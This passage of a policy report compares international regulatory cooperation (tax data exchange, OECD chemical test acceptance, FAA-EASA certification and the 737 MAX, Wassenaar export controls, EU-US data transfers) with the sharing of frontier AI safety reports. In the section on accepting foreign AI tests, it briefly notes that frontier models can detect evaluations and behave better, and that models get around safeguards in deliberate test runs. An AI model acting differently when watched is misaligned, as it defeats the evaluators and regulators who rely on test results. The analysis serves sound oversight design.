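The United States did not join, arguing that its FATCA agreements already provided for exchange. It had less to gain than others because it was already receiving the data it wanted. Banks elsewhere now run two sets of checks, one for American citizens and one for foreign tax residents. The US also automatically reports less about foreigners' American accounts to their home countries than it would if it took part.

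FATCA is probably the clearest case of a unilateral reporting rule that led to a common standard. It also shows the risk of relying on the country that acts first. The threat that made FATCA work let the United States get the information it wanted without providing as much in return, so it had little reason to accept a standard that would have cost American banks more.

### The case before the EU court

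In 2020 a Belgian bank asked a customer, identified in court papers as JC, to fill in an American tax form. JC is an "accidental American", someone who is a citizen because he was born in the United States but has no other real tie to it. He and an association of people in the same position complained to the Belgian data protection authority.

The Belgian Data Protection Authority banned the transfers of accidental Americans' data in May 2023, but a Brussels court annulled the ban that December because the authority had not given adequate reasons. In April 2025 a different panel of the authority again found that the transfers broke the GDPR and gave the Belgian finance ministry one year to fix them. The ministry appealed again, and the court decided to refer 13 questions to the EU Court of Justice. The authority's *FATCA* (2025) summarises them.

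The central question concerns Article 96 of the GDPR, which keeps in force international agreements that governments concluded before 24 May 2016, if they complied with EU law at the time. Belgium says that this protects its agreement. The authority replies that the agreement never complied, because it covers all US nationals, not just those who seem likely to evade tax, and sets no limit on how long the US may keep the data. The EU court must decide whether these objections are right, who has to prove compliance, and whether Article 96 can protect such an agreement indefinitely.

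France's highest administrative court upheld a similar agreement in 2019. The Brussels court was not persuaded, partly because the EU court had since set stricter limits on how tax authorities collect data in bulk. PPC Land expects a ruling in 2027 or 2028.

Governments may change the law first. Spain proposed in April 2026 to amend the GDPR's exceptions for transfers of personal data abroad, and its follow-up paper in September named FATCA. According to Colliander, the draft of a wider reform of the EU's digital rules now says that tax cooperation can make a transfer necessary for important reasons of public interest. The member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal wants a committee vote before February 2027. Law360's *EU Privacy Board Urged To Confirm Limits On Tax Data Swaps* reports that an association of accidental Americans has asked the EU's data protection board to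 confirm that its limits on large, systematic transfers will still apply.

Sending the data through governments solved the banks' problem and moved the legal dispute to the governments. The system worked despite the lack of reciprocity, which later became one of the grounds for the Belgian decision. The rest of the case is mostly about private individuals' data, which training reports hardly need.

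### How well finance fits AI

The most obvious difference is that thousands of banks report huge numbers of swaps and accounts, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models. Regulators can therefore probably match two reports on the same model without an elaborate system of codes. A common form should also be easier to agree on, since a few companies can change their procedures faster than thousands of banks can.

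Masking works for swap reports because the client's name is the secret and the rest is useful without it. It fits reports on frontier models badly, since the sensitive part is what the tests found and the developer's name is usually already known. Removing the name also wouldn't hide much, because a regulator who read that someone in California was training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations would have only a few companies to consider. A pseudonym could still have helped with the American proposal on cloud customers, under which suppliers would have reported on their customers' business. The US government could have learned how much compute an unnamed foreign customer was using and asked for the name only if it had a good reason.

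Client consent also matters less for AI, because a developer mostly reports its own secrets. The more serious obstacle is the need for an export licence or other permission from the developer's government. The nearest parallel is Saudi Arabia, where a bank that had its client's consent could still need the monetary authority's approval. The Financial Stability Board treated that as a barrier unless the authority had said publicly that it would approve, because a bank could not rely on a private expectation of approval.

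It is less clear who would have FATCA's kind of leverage over AI developers. The EU can fine a developer or restrict its model, but if the developer withdraws, Europeans lose a product that they may not be able to replace. Under FATCA, losing access to American markets hurt a foreign bank far more than it hurt the United States. The EU would also risk American trade retaliation. The US government could pressure foreign developers through their access to chips and cloud services, but it already has authority over most frontier developers because they are American, so it needs other governments' help less than it did in tax.

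For the same reason, sending AI reports through the home government would reverse the direction of FATCA, under which many governments collect data for one. The home government would collect most of the AI data that many others want, and could decide when to pass it on. Tax authorities have little room to do this because their agreements list the data to be shared and set an annual date. An agreement on AI reports would need similar limits. Without them, a country in Australia's position after the Medicare breach might still have to wait for information, from Washington instead of OpenAI.

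Reciprocity looks more promising because each side has something the other lacks. The AI Office receives unpublished model reports, and the US government has test results and early access that European officials want. Swap regulators also tended to prefer reciprocal agreements, even where the law did not require them. But negotiators would need to check that the other side can legally sign the terms, which was the problem with the indemnity clause. Asking a foreign AI regulator to accept unlimited liability for leaks could fail for the same reason.

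Neither case offers much guidance on information that is dangerous in itself. A leaked tax file harms the people named in it, and a leaked swap report may cost a client money, but a leaked AI test report containing working attack code could harm people with no connection to the developer or either government. Swap regulators could aim for direct access to each other's databases because more readers added only a modest risk. Each new reader of the most sensitive AI test results adds more risk than that, so confidentiality terms that satisfied the CFTC might not satisfy an export-control or intelligence official.

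## Accepting another country's tests: chemicals and aircraft

Swap and tax reports contain fairly simple facts, such as the size of a trade or the balance of an account. A safety test is harder to share, because a government that relies on a foreign test also relies on the people who ran it. In a mutual recognition agreement, each side accepts the other's tests, audits or certificates while keeping its own rules. Chemicals regulators have accepted each other's test data since 1981, and American and European aviation authorities rely on each other's approval of whole aircraft.

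### Test once, accept everywhere

In the 1970s some governments discovered that testing laboratories had sent them fraudulent studies, according to the OECD (2015). Companies that sold the same chemical in several countries might also have to repeat tests in each. The OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) addressed both problems. It requires members to accept each other's data if the laboratory used the OECD's agreed test methods and followed its Principles of Good Laboratory Practice.

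More than 160 agreed methods now cover toxicity, how a substance breaks down in the environment, and similar matters. Good laboratory practice covers how a laboratory runs and records a study. One study director takes responsibility for each study, staff write a plan before they start, and people outside the study check its quality. The laboratory keeps the raw data so that an inspector can trace a result back to the original records long afterwards.

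Each country inspects its own laboratories and audits some of their studies. About every ten years, two or three officials from other national programmes check the country's inspectors by watching a full inspection. The Government of Canada notes that a 1989 OECD act limited the duty to accept another country's data to cases where that country has a monitoring authority. The duty also depends on the type of product. If a country inspects only laboratories that test industrial chemicals, the others need not accept its pesticide data.

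If an Indian laboratory tests a new pesticide on fish and the manufacturer sends the study to Japan, Japan cannot ask for the study to be repeated, but it still decides for itself whether to allow the pesticide. It can interpret the results more strictly than India does, require a different test if it needs more information, and keep the pesticide off its market.

Countries outside the OECD can join the system in stages. A newcomer first agrees to accept the other participants' data. They don't have to accept its data until it has built an inspection programme and passed an evaluation. Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand have done this, according to the OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety*. A laboratory in a country outside the system can't qualify by inviting inspectors from a participating country, because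 participants rely on continuing supervision by the laboratory's own government.

In 2019 the OECD estimated that its whole chemical safety programme saved governments and industry about €309 million a year after costs. About two thirds of the savings came from pesticides, for which the OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* sets out the arithmetic. Companies introduce about 11 new pesticides a year and spend €21.5 million on testing each one, or €236.5 million in total. They sell them in 3.5 world regions on average. The OECD assumed that without the system, each of the other 2.5 regions would reject 35% of the data and require new tests:

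2.5 × 35% × €236.5 million ≈ €207 million

The 35% rejection rate is an estimate from an industry survey. The OECD considers it conservative because regulators might well reject more data from unfamiliar methods. Even if they rejected only 10%, the saving on pesticides would be about €59 million, seven times the programme's yearly cost.

The OECD also wrote common formats for pesticide applications and government reviews, which saved only about €4 million a year. Almost all the other savings came from companies not having to repeat tests.

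### How Europe came to miss MCAS

Aviation authorities go further than sharing data. Under an agreement in force since 1 May 2011, the US and the EU accept each other's approvals and findings that an aircraft complies with the rules, according to European Sources Online. One reason, given in the preamble to the FAA's *Agreement between the United States of America and the European Community*, is the burden that "redundant regulatory oversight" places on industry.

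The authority in the manufacturer's home country, which for Boeing is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), does most of the work of certifying an aircraft design. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then "validates" the design, concentrating on new technology, difficult compliance questions and differences between European and American rules. Patrick Ky, then EASA's director, said it was "simply impossible" to go through all the analysis that manufacturers produce, according to AINonline's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship* (2019).

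Boeing applied to the FAA and EASA in June 2012 for approval of the 737 MAX, the fourth generation of a 1960s design, and had both approvals by March 2017. EASA looked closely at the new engines, the electronically controlled spoilers and the cockpit displays, but paid much less attention to software called MCAS. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), nobody had adequately pointed out to the agency that MCAS was new or critical.

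MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions to provide the stability margins the rules require. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had classed unintended activation as a "major" failure rather than a "hazardous" or "catastrophic" one, which allowed a less rigorous analysis.

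A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

### How EASA withdrew its trust

EASA kept relying on the FAA after the first 737 MAX crash. On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered new instructions for pilots, and EASA adopted the order the same day. But after the second crash, EASA suspended all 737 MAX flights in Europe on 12 March 2019, one day after China's regulator grounded the aircraft and one day before the FAA did.

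On 1 April EASA told the FAA that there would be "no delegation" on safety approval. The BBC's *Europe will not accept US verdict on 737 Max safety* called this a significant break with established practice. EASA insisted on certifying all of Boeing's design changes itself. It also wanted to review safety-critical systems that the 2011 agreement left to the FAA, a demand that Ky admitted was "not very popular with our American colleagues".

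About 20 EASA experts worked on the aircraft for some 20 months, according to EASA (2020). They found that a fault in one bundle of wires could make the stabiliser, the adjustable surface on the tail, move by itself. The original certification should have eliminated that risk.

EASA and the FAA ended up requiring the same changes to the aircraft but differed on two operating rules. EASA explicitly let pilots silence a false stall warning, and it temporarily banned the autopilot for certain high-precision landings. The separate review therefore led to little lasting disagreement, but it gave EASA its own grounds for approving the aircraft.

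EASA stopped relying on the FAA for one aircraft but stayed in the agreement, and it then relied less on the FAA for other aircraft too. In January 2021 Ky told the European Parliament that EASA had been getting less and less involved in projects the FAA approved and had now "stopped this trend", as reported in The National's *Europe pledges closer scrutiny of future US jets*. The failure in American certification also led EASA to scrutinize aircraft from Canada and Brazil more closely.

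EASA could do all this because it still had experts who could take over the work. A smaller authority that had stopped doing its own reviews could have grounded the MAX, but would have had to rely on someone else to judge when it was safe to fly again.

### What trade law requires

The World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade encourages governments to rely on each other's standards and tests. Members must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. They must also give "positive consideration" to accepting another member's regulations as equivalent if satisfied that those regulations achieve the same aims as their own. They should accept foreign test results "whenever possible", provided that the foreign procedure gives as much assurance as their own.

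These phrases leave a government a lot of room to refuse. The OECD's duty to accept chemical data is stricter, since a regulator cannot reject a qualifying study out of preference for its own laboratories. According to the OECD's *Council acts on mutual acceptance of data*, such decisions bind every member that did not abstain. The OECD also encourages companies to tell its secretariat when a country refuses a valid study.

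The WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade covers goods. A robot with an AI model inside is a good, but a customer in France who uses a model running on servers in California is probably buying a service. WTO members have never settled how to classify downloaded software, so the status of downloadable model weights is unclear.

A separate treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services, allows members to recognise foreign licences and certificates but does not require them to. A member that recognises one country's must give others a chance to negotiate similar treatment. These provisions concern a supplier's qualifications, whereas an AI test report is about a model.

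Even for goods, a duty to report a training run may fall outside the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, because it does not require the product to have particular characteristics. WTO law therefore does little to help an American developer get the AI Office to accept an American test. If ISO published a standard for testing frontier models, WTO law could matter more for goods that contain AI, because governments would need a reason to depart from the standard.

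### Why AI tests are harder to accept

Chemical tests change too. The OECD has amended its test methods almost every year. It announced 56 updates in June 2025 (Slankster-Schmierer, *OECD Releases 2025 Test Guideline Programme Updates*, 2025) and published two new methods for nanomaterials in July 2026 (National Law Review, *OECD Issues Two New Test Guidelines for Nanomaterials*, 2026). But governments agree on these changes, and an old study often remains useful because the substance is still the same.

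AI evaluations can go out of date within months. A test can no longer distinguish the best models once they all score near the maximum. Better prompts or tools can also reveal a skill that an earlier test missed, so a reassuring result from January may be wrong by June even if the model hasn't changed.

Developers, however, alter their models by training them further, connecting them to new tools and changing their filters. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a regulator could not have used a test of Fable's safeguards to judge how Mythos would respond to a dangerous request. Evaluating the inspectors every ten years would also be far too infrequent, because ten years ago nobody had built a modern large language model.

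The most basic difference from chemicals is that frontier models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. A laboratory could then follow every rule of good practice and still reach a false conclusion.

Volkswagen deliberately created a similar problem by selling diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. Measurements on the road helped expose this. AI testers likewise need evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use. A model can also mistake a real situation for a test, as Anthropic's models did in the 2026 security tests when they took real companies' systems for part of the exercise.

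The aircraft case resembles AI more closely in that regulators rely on others to decide what deserves attention. EASA missed MCAS partly because it concentrated on the features that others had presented as important. A foreign AI test report likewise covers only the dangers that the developer or the foreign institute chose to test. A report written only to satisfy California's law, for example, could leave out harmful manipulation. Boeing itself classified how serious an MCAS failure would be, much as companies choose their own thresholds for severe risk under the Seoul commitments.

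When countries accept each other's tests, a pesticide company saves millions by not repeating them. AI developers would save less because they can already use one set of results in several countries. Governments that lack the staff or access to test a frontier model themselves would benefit most, but they are also the least able to notice a bad report.

### What would have to exist first

Before one government could safely accept another's test report on a frontier model, they would need most of the following:

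- an agreed method for each danger that fixes the details the AI institutes' joint tests found to matter, such as the number of attempts
- a precise description of what the institute tested, including the model's version, tools and safeguards, with a rule on which later changes cancel the result
- full records, so that a foreign inspector can compare a score with the model's actual answers
- government supervision of the testers, whether public institutes or private evaluators, which other governments check every year or two
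- a way to estimate whether the model recognised the test and changed its behaviour
- a duty on the developer to point out new capabilities, and to tell everyone who relied on the report about any incident that contradicts it
- an expiry date, probably within months
- a right to repeat the test, or to reject the report for one model without ending the whole agreement.

The right to repeat a test is of little use without access to the model. For an agreement to keep working after another order like the American one of June 2026, the other side's testers would need a standing export licence.

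Testers are probably furthest from a reliable way to tell whether a model has changed its behaviour because it recognised a test. The other items mostly require agreement, staff and money. Governments could begin with one narrow field, such as hacking, much as the OECD's duty applies to one type of product at a time.

They could also accept findings that a model is dangerous before they accept findings that a model is safe. If a British institute shows that a model can write a working attack on a power grid, and supplies the records, American officials don't need to ask whether the model was hiding its abilities, as they would if the institute had found no such ability.

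## Agreements that had to be reopened: software export controls and personal data

Two technology agreements have been harder to keep than the one between the American and European aviation authorities, which survived the 737 MAX crashes. In 2013, 41 states agreed to control exports of hacking tools. When the US government drafted its own version of the controls, it learned that the shared wording would also restrict the people who defend computers. Since 2000, the EU and the United States have set up three successive schemes that let companies send Europeans' personal data across the Atlantic. The EU's highest court has struck down two of them, and a challenge to the third is now before it.

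### A control aimed at spyware

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that agree on which weapons and "dual-use" goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to control for export. The group cannot grant or refuse licences. Its members approve changes to the lists by consensus every December, and each government then writes them into its own law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) explains that common lists keep American companies on equal terms with competitors in other member states.

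In December 2013 the members added tools for "intrusion software" to the list. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* describes the target as spyware, also known as "state trojans". The shared definition covers software that evades a computer's monitoring tools or defeats its protections, and also takes data, changes data, or makes a program follow outside instructions.

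The members controlled the systems that generate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it. They left the software itself uncontrolled, so a traveller with an infected phone is not exporting a controlled item. The control on knowledge caused much of the later trouble, because a researcher who reports a security flaw to the company that has to fix it often has to show how an attacker could exploit it, and much the same explanation would help someone write intrusion software.

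### The American draft

The EU adopted the control in October 2014. BIS had promised a draft by September 2014 but did not publish it until May 2015. Export Law Blog had guessed that the agency was struggling with an overbroad definition, but found that the draft copied the shared wording without clarifying what it covered.

The American draft was therefore broad because of the licensing rules BIS attached to it, not because its definition was broader than the one the allies had accepted. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, and almost none of the usual exceptions applied. BIS would have looked favourably on sales to commercial partners in friendly countries and to the British, Australian and New Zealand governments, but exporters would still have had to apply. The EU's licensing rules generally apply only to goods that leave the EU, so a French company could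 normally send the same tool to a German customer without a licence.

BIS also planned to refuse most licences for products with "zero-day" capabilities, which exploit flaws the software's maker doesn't know about, or "rootkit" capabilities, which hide an intruder's presence. Applicants would have had to hand over the relevant source code if BIS asked. ArentFox Schiff's *Tech Industry Objects to Potential BIS Rule Change to Cybersecurity Items* called the licensing policy "relatively stringent".

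BIS stated that the new entries covered penetration-testing products, which companies use to attack their own networks and find weaknesses. They also covered "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities" of computers. American export law also treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so a US security team with members from several countries might have needed a licence to discuss a bug internally.

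An American researcher who found a serious flaw in a Japanese company's router might have had to wait for a licence before privately telling the company how an attacker could use it. The researcher would not have needed a licence to publish the details for everyone, including attackers, because US export rules do not cover published information.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received almost 300 comments on the draft. According to its *Information Security Controls* (2021), many commenters said the entries covered more than their drafters intended and described the items inaccurately. Many also objected to the licensing burden on legitimate business and warned that the control on technical knowledge could "cripple legitimate cybersecurity research". Even Privacy International, which campaigns against surveillance, thought the draft lacked clear protection for research.

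BIS did not have to hold the consultation, because American law exempts rules on military and foreign affairs from the usual duty to seek public comment. It did so partly because, as it admitted, the rule's impact was "unknown to BIS", although it assumed that it already controlled most of the products because they used encryption. Researchers therefore found the problem while the rule was still a draft, before anyone had broken it by reporting a bug.

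### Repairing the text and the national rule

The United States went back to the other members in 2016 and 2017 to renegotiate the shared text, rather than have BIS narrow only its own rule. It had committed itself to controlling everything on the list, so a much narrower American rule would have conflicted with that commitment. Nor would a narrower American rule have helped a German researcher who wanted to warn an American company, because the researcher had to follow the German version of the same text.

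In December 2017 the members published three main changes:

- They limited the control on hardware and software to tools for the "command and control" of intrusion software, which describes malicious products more precisely.
- They excluded technical knowledge that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident.
- They excluded products that only provide basic software updates, since an ordinary updater also changes how a program runs.

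The United States then took almost four years to add the new text to its own rules. BIS published the changes in October 2021 and set a start date of 19 January 2022, more than eight years after the members first agreed on the control.

The 2021 rule also added an exception that lets exporters send these items to most countries without applying for a licence. The exception does not cover embargoed countries, and it restricts sales to many governments and private buyers in countries that worry American officials, such as China. Nobody may use it if they know, or have reason to know, that the buyer will break into a system without the owner's permission. As a rough guide to the effect, BIS looked at 980 shipments in related product categories in 2020 and found that 120, or about 12%, had gone to destinations where the exporter would now need a licence.

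The complaints about scope and research thus concerned the shared text, which only the members together could change. The complaint about the licensing burden mostly concerned BIS's own choices, and BIS dealt with it alone.

The faults in the text came to light only when the United States drafted a strict national version. A government that rarely requires licences may not notice that its definition is too wide. The American draft would have required licences for thousands of ordinary exchanges, so the people affected had good reason to read the definition closely. The size of the American security industry and the open consultation probably also helped. In this case a national rule improved the common standard, though the United States took eight years to apply a control it had promised.

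### Safe Harbour and Privacy Shield

The data agreements failed for a different reason. Officials on both sides were satisfied with them, but the judges were not.

The simplest legal basis for sending personal data out of the EU is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that another country gives the data protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own. The decision is a form of equivalence, and once the Commission has adopted it, companies need no further permission.

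The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the two sides designed a scheme in which American companies publicly commit to a set of privacy principles. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against a company that breaks its commitment. The European Commission then treats companies in the scheme as providing adequate protection.

The first version, Safe Harbour, dates from 2000. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for American intelligence, revealed how much data the agencies obtained from technology companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, then complained about Facebook's transfers of data to the United States. His case reached the EU Court of Justice, which struck down Safe Harbour in October 2015 because companies' promises did not protect European users from the American government. US national security law took priority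 over those promises, and Europeans had no effective way to complain to an American court.

Privacy Shield replaced it in 2016. The US government added written assurances about the limits of its surveillance and appointed an ombudsperson in the State Department to handle complaints from Europeans. In July 2020 the court struck down Privacy Shield as well. It found that American surveillance still went further than strictly necessary, and that the ombudsperson was not independent and could not bind the intelligence agencies. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) attributes both rulings to the agreements' failure to meet European standards for privacy and redress.

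In both cases the Commission had negotiated with the US government and said it was satisfied. But it cannot waive rights that the EU's treaties give to individuals, so one determined complainant could undo an agreement that thousands of companies relied on.

### The third agreement

President Biden issued Executive Order 14086 in October 2022 to make a third attempt possible. The order limited surveillance to what was necessary and proportionate, and it led to a Data Protection Review Court for complaints from Europeans. The Commission relied on it when approving the EU-US Data Privacy Framework in July 2023. The framework had more than 3,700 participants by November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026).

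Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, to annul the approval. The General Court dismissed the whole case on 3 September 2025. It reasoned in part that American protection need not be identical to Europe's, as Clifford Chance's *Transatlantic data transfers* (2025) explains. Latombe appealed on 31 October, asking the Court of Justice to annul the Commission's decision or else send the case back, according to the notice of appeal on EUR-Lex. The Court of Justice had not ruled by 19 November 2026.

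The General Court considered the facts as they stood in 2023, and those facts have since changed. Biometric Update's *Trump’s firing of FTC members puts US-EU data transfers at risks* reported that President Trump had fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, two months after the White House forced out the Democratic members of the board that oversees privacy in intelligence work. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the President may remove FTC commissioners without giving a reason.

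The same day, Schrems's privacy group, noyb, called on the Commission to withdraw its approval. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, noyb counts 259 references to the FTC in the approval and argues that the agency is no longer independent. The EU's data protection authorities were more cautious. Talus (2026) wrote for them on 31 July, in *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, asking the Commission to "closely assess" whether the ruling affects the framework. Schrems said in August that his lawyers were drafting a new challenge, but Duball reports that he had not filed it by mid-November.

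Officials on both sides say that little has changed. Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the US Commerce Department, told a conference in November that the FTC still had the power and the duty to enforce companies' commitments. He added that a complaint reaches the FTC only if the company, an independent dispute body and an arbitrator have all failed to settle it. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said that the ruling mostly affected the framework's commercial side rather than the American government's access to data.

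Klingvall's distinction matters because the court struck down the first two schemes over government access. The IAPP opinion article *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress* also rejects the claim that the loss of the FTC's independence brings down the Review Court.

But the framework could also be struck down on grounds other than surveillance. Verfassungsblog's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026) points out that the GDPR requires the Commission to consider whether the other country has an independent supervisory authority. The EU court has also required European regulators to be independent even when they supervise only private companies. These are serious arguments, and the Commission has not answered them in detail. It is quite possible that the framework will survive Latombe's appeal, which concerns the situation in 2023, and then be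 struck down after a later complaint about the FTC.

Verfassungsblog suggests that the President could repair the damage with an executive order restoring the independence of the officials who protect European data. But a later President could revoke it, and the removed members of the intelligence oversight bodies already say that their removal violated the existing order. *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* (Nash, 2025) described the framework as "vulnerable to shifts in Washington" seven months before the *Slaughter* ruling.

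### The CLOUD Act

A related conflict began in 2013, when American prosecutors obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails, which the company stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, arguing that the warrant did not apply to data stored in Ireland. The dispute reached the Supreme Court, but Congress settled it in March 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act, which requires American providers to hand over data they control wherever they store it.

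By itself, that rule makes true conflicts more likely, since the GDPR limits what companies may send abroad on a foreign authority's order. Other governments still object to it. On 23 November 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats in a cable to counter their concerns, according to The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns* (2026), which drew on a Reuters story. TechCentral's *US pushes back* (2026) describes the cable as a response to efforts around the world to keep data out of American reach.

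The Act also provides a way to resolve the reverse conflict. US law used to forbid American providers to give the contents of messages directly to a foreign government. If a British detective investigating a murder in London obtained a valid British order for a suspect's messages, the American provider would break American law by obeying it, which was a true conflict in the sense of *Hartford*. The police had to send the request through the US government instead, which often took many months.

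The CLOUD Act lifts the American prohibition for countries that make an agreement with the United States. The Attorney General must first certify that the country's law protects privacy and civil liberties, and Congress then has 180 days to block the agreement. Each foreign order must concern a serious crime, identify a specific person, account or device, and be open to review by a judge or another independent authority. It may not target Americans or people in the United States. The detective can send an order that meets these conditions straight to the provider.

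The Act also lets a provider ask an American judge to cancel or change an American order if the order concerns a foreign customer who lives outside the United States and obeying it would risk breaking a partner country's law. The partner has to offer providers a similar right. For data in countries that are not partners, the provider has to rely on the kind of balancing that courts have used since *Aérospatiale*.

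Britain's CLOUD Act agreement with the United States took effect in October 2022 and Australia's in January 2024. The EU and the United States opened talks on one in 2019. FATCA agreements spread much faster, but they had the threat of a tax behind them, and the CLOUD Act's conditions are hard to meet.

The CLOUD Act agreements have a firmer basis in American law than the Data Privacy Framework. A provider that answers a British order relies on an act of Congress that removed the prohibition on doing so, and a new President could not restore that prohibition just by revoking an executive order. Either government can still end the agreement, and the prohibition would then apply again, but companies would at least know what the law required.

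### What applies to AI reports

An agreement between regulators to exchange unpublished AI reports could prove as fragile as the data agreements were. For example, the AI Office might want to give an American agency a developer's test results under the kind of confidentiality arrangement that Article 78 of the AI Act requires. If the American guarantee were a letter from the agency or an executive order, the next administration could withdraw it. The developer might also ask an EU court to rule that the guarantee had never been adequate, much as Latombe did for personal data.

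Informal goodwill gives even less protection. Anthropic showed the US government its new model before release and cooperated in reducing the risks, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), but the government still imposed the June 2026 export controls. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach to controlling AI volatile.

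When American law forbids a developer from giving a foreign regulator information the regulator needs, an act of Congress would be the most reliable remedy. The existing CLOUD Act agreements cannot be used for this because they cover criminal investigations, not routine supervision. But they show that Congress will sometimes lift a prohibition in advance for countries that meet published conditions.

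Much of the necessary permission already exists for hacking tools. If a model finds a flaw in a foreign company's software, its developer can normally explain the flaw to that company, because the 2017 text excludes vulnerability disclosure. The exclusion also covers disclosure to governments, so the export rules on intrusion tools gave OpenAI no obvious reason to delay its warning to Services Australia. It less clearly covers a report to the AI Office, because the office supervises developers and does not repair software. But the 2021 exception covers most exports to Belgium, so a developer probably would not need a separate licence to send exploit details to the office in Brussels. Neither provision helps with model weights or instructions for making a pathogen.

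BIS also kept the right to ask for information about exchanges that fall under the exclusion. A government that exempted AI safety reports from export licensing could do the same to check for misuse of the exemption.

The Wassenaar episode also shows that a shared definition can affect people it was not aimed at. Its members wrote the text with spyware sellers in mind, but most of the people who complained about it were trying to stop attacks. A shared definition of an AI incident could create much the same problem. If it covered every case in which a model gets around a safeguard, it would include behaviour that testers provoke deliberately. Under that definition, if 1% of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed in July had involved such behaviour, the company would have had about 1,400 incidents to report. California avoids part of this problem by excluding deception in tests designed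 to provoke it. The people who run the tests are more likely than diplomats to notice when a draft lacks such an exclusion.

Delay matters more for AI, because a definition of a dangerous capability could be obsolete long before a correction as slow as Wassenaar's took effect.

The comparison with export controls is imperfect because a control forbids an activity until the government permits it, while a reporting duty lets the activity continue. An overbroad reporting rule wastes staff time and may make important reports harder to find among trivial ones, but it would not stop a researcher from warning a company about a flaw.

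Personal data differs from AI reports mainly in who can object. Millions of Europeans have a right to privacy in data that crosses the Atlantic, and any of them might bring a challenge like Schrems's. A training report contains hardly any personal data, so the most likely person to sue is the developer, over its trade secrets. If the developer won, a handful of companies would have to file separately with each regulator, which is much less disruptive than ending the legal basis for 3,700 companies' transfers. But officials would still know what they had already read, and if the report contained a working method of attack, the damage might be permanent.

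## How frontier AI reports could be made compatible

Governments could merge much of their frontier AI reporting and still keep their own rules. Safety frameworks and incident reports are the easiest to merge because the main laws already ask for similar content. Test results will take longer to merge. Details of how a company protects its models should mostly stay out of merged reports. Only the EU requires notice of a training run, so there is no second form to merge it with.

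### Clauses already in state law

California, New York and Illinois each have a kind of equivalence clause, which lets a federal rule replace some or all of the state's own requirements. California's covers only incident reports. According to the text on Counsel Stack, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. A developer then declares that it will follow the federal standard, and California treats it as complying for as long as it follows that standard.

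A developer that makes this declaration and then breaks the federal standard also breaks California law. A large company that opted in could therefore face a state penalty of up to $1 million for violating a federal guidance document, which normally isn't binding. The Trump administration could publish such guidance without giving up its preference for voluntary arrangements.

The federal standard doesn't have to require reports to California, so the state might stop receiving them. New York copied the clause, but the New York State Senate's text requires a developer that follows a federal standard to send its reports to New York at the same time as it sends them to federal authorities. Similarly, American swap regulators refused to accept a foreign reporting rule unless they could read the reports.

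Illinois's clause covers the whole Act, but Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, points out that the federal standard must also match the state's requirements on catastrophic risk and independent audits. One federal standard could therefore replace incident reporting in all three states only if it met each state's strictest conditions, including a 72-hour deadline for New York and Illinois and an annual audit for Illinois. A federal rule with a 15-day deadline would probably qualify only in California.

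None of these clauses mentions foreign rules, so a report under the EU's Code of Practice cannot replace an American one. Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, shows how a legislature could allow this. It would protect developers from liability for certain mass harms if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer with a similar protocol could qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's requirements under Article 56 of the AI Act, which covers codes of practice. A legislature could adopt the clause on EU requirements without the liability shield, which is a far bigger concession than compatibility requires.

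The EU lets companies that haven't signed the Code compare their own measures with it. An American developer could submit the framework it wrote for California with an annex on manipulation and fundamental rights. The AI Office would judge the document on its content, so nobody would have to decide whether California's law as a whole is equivalent to Europe's.

So far, copying California, as New York did, has done more for compatibility than any of these equivalence clauses, which will have no effect until a federal standard qualifies. Wilson Sonsini notes that Connecticut has also used California's thresholds, in a law that protects whistleblowers.

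### Who would write the federal standard

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes its central idea as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would put the content of the three state laws into federal law and then stop the states from regulating separately. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had their own bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) presents OpenAI's approach as groundwork for a US-led global framework.

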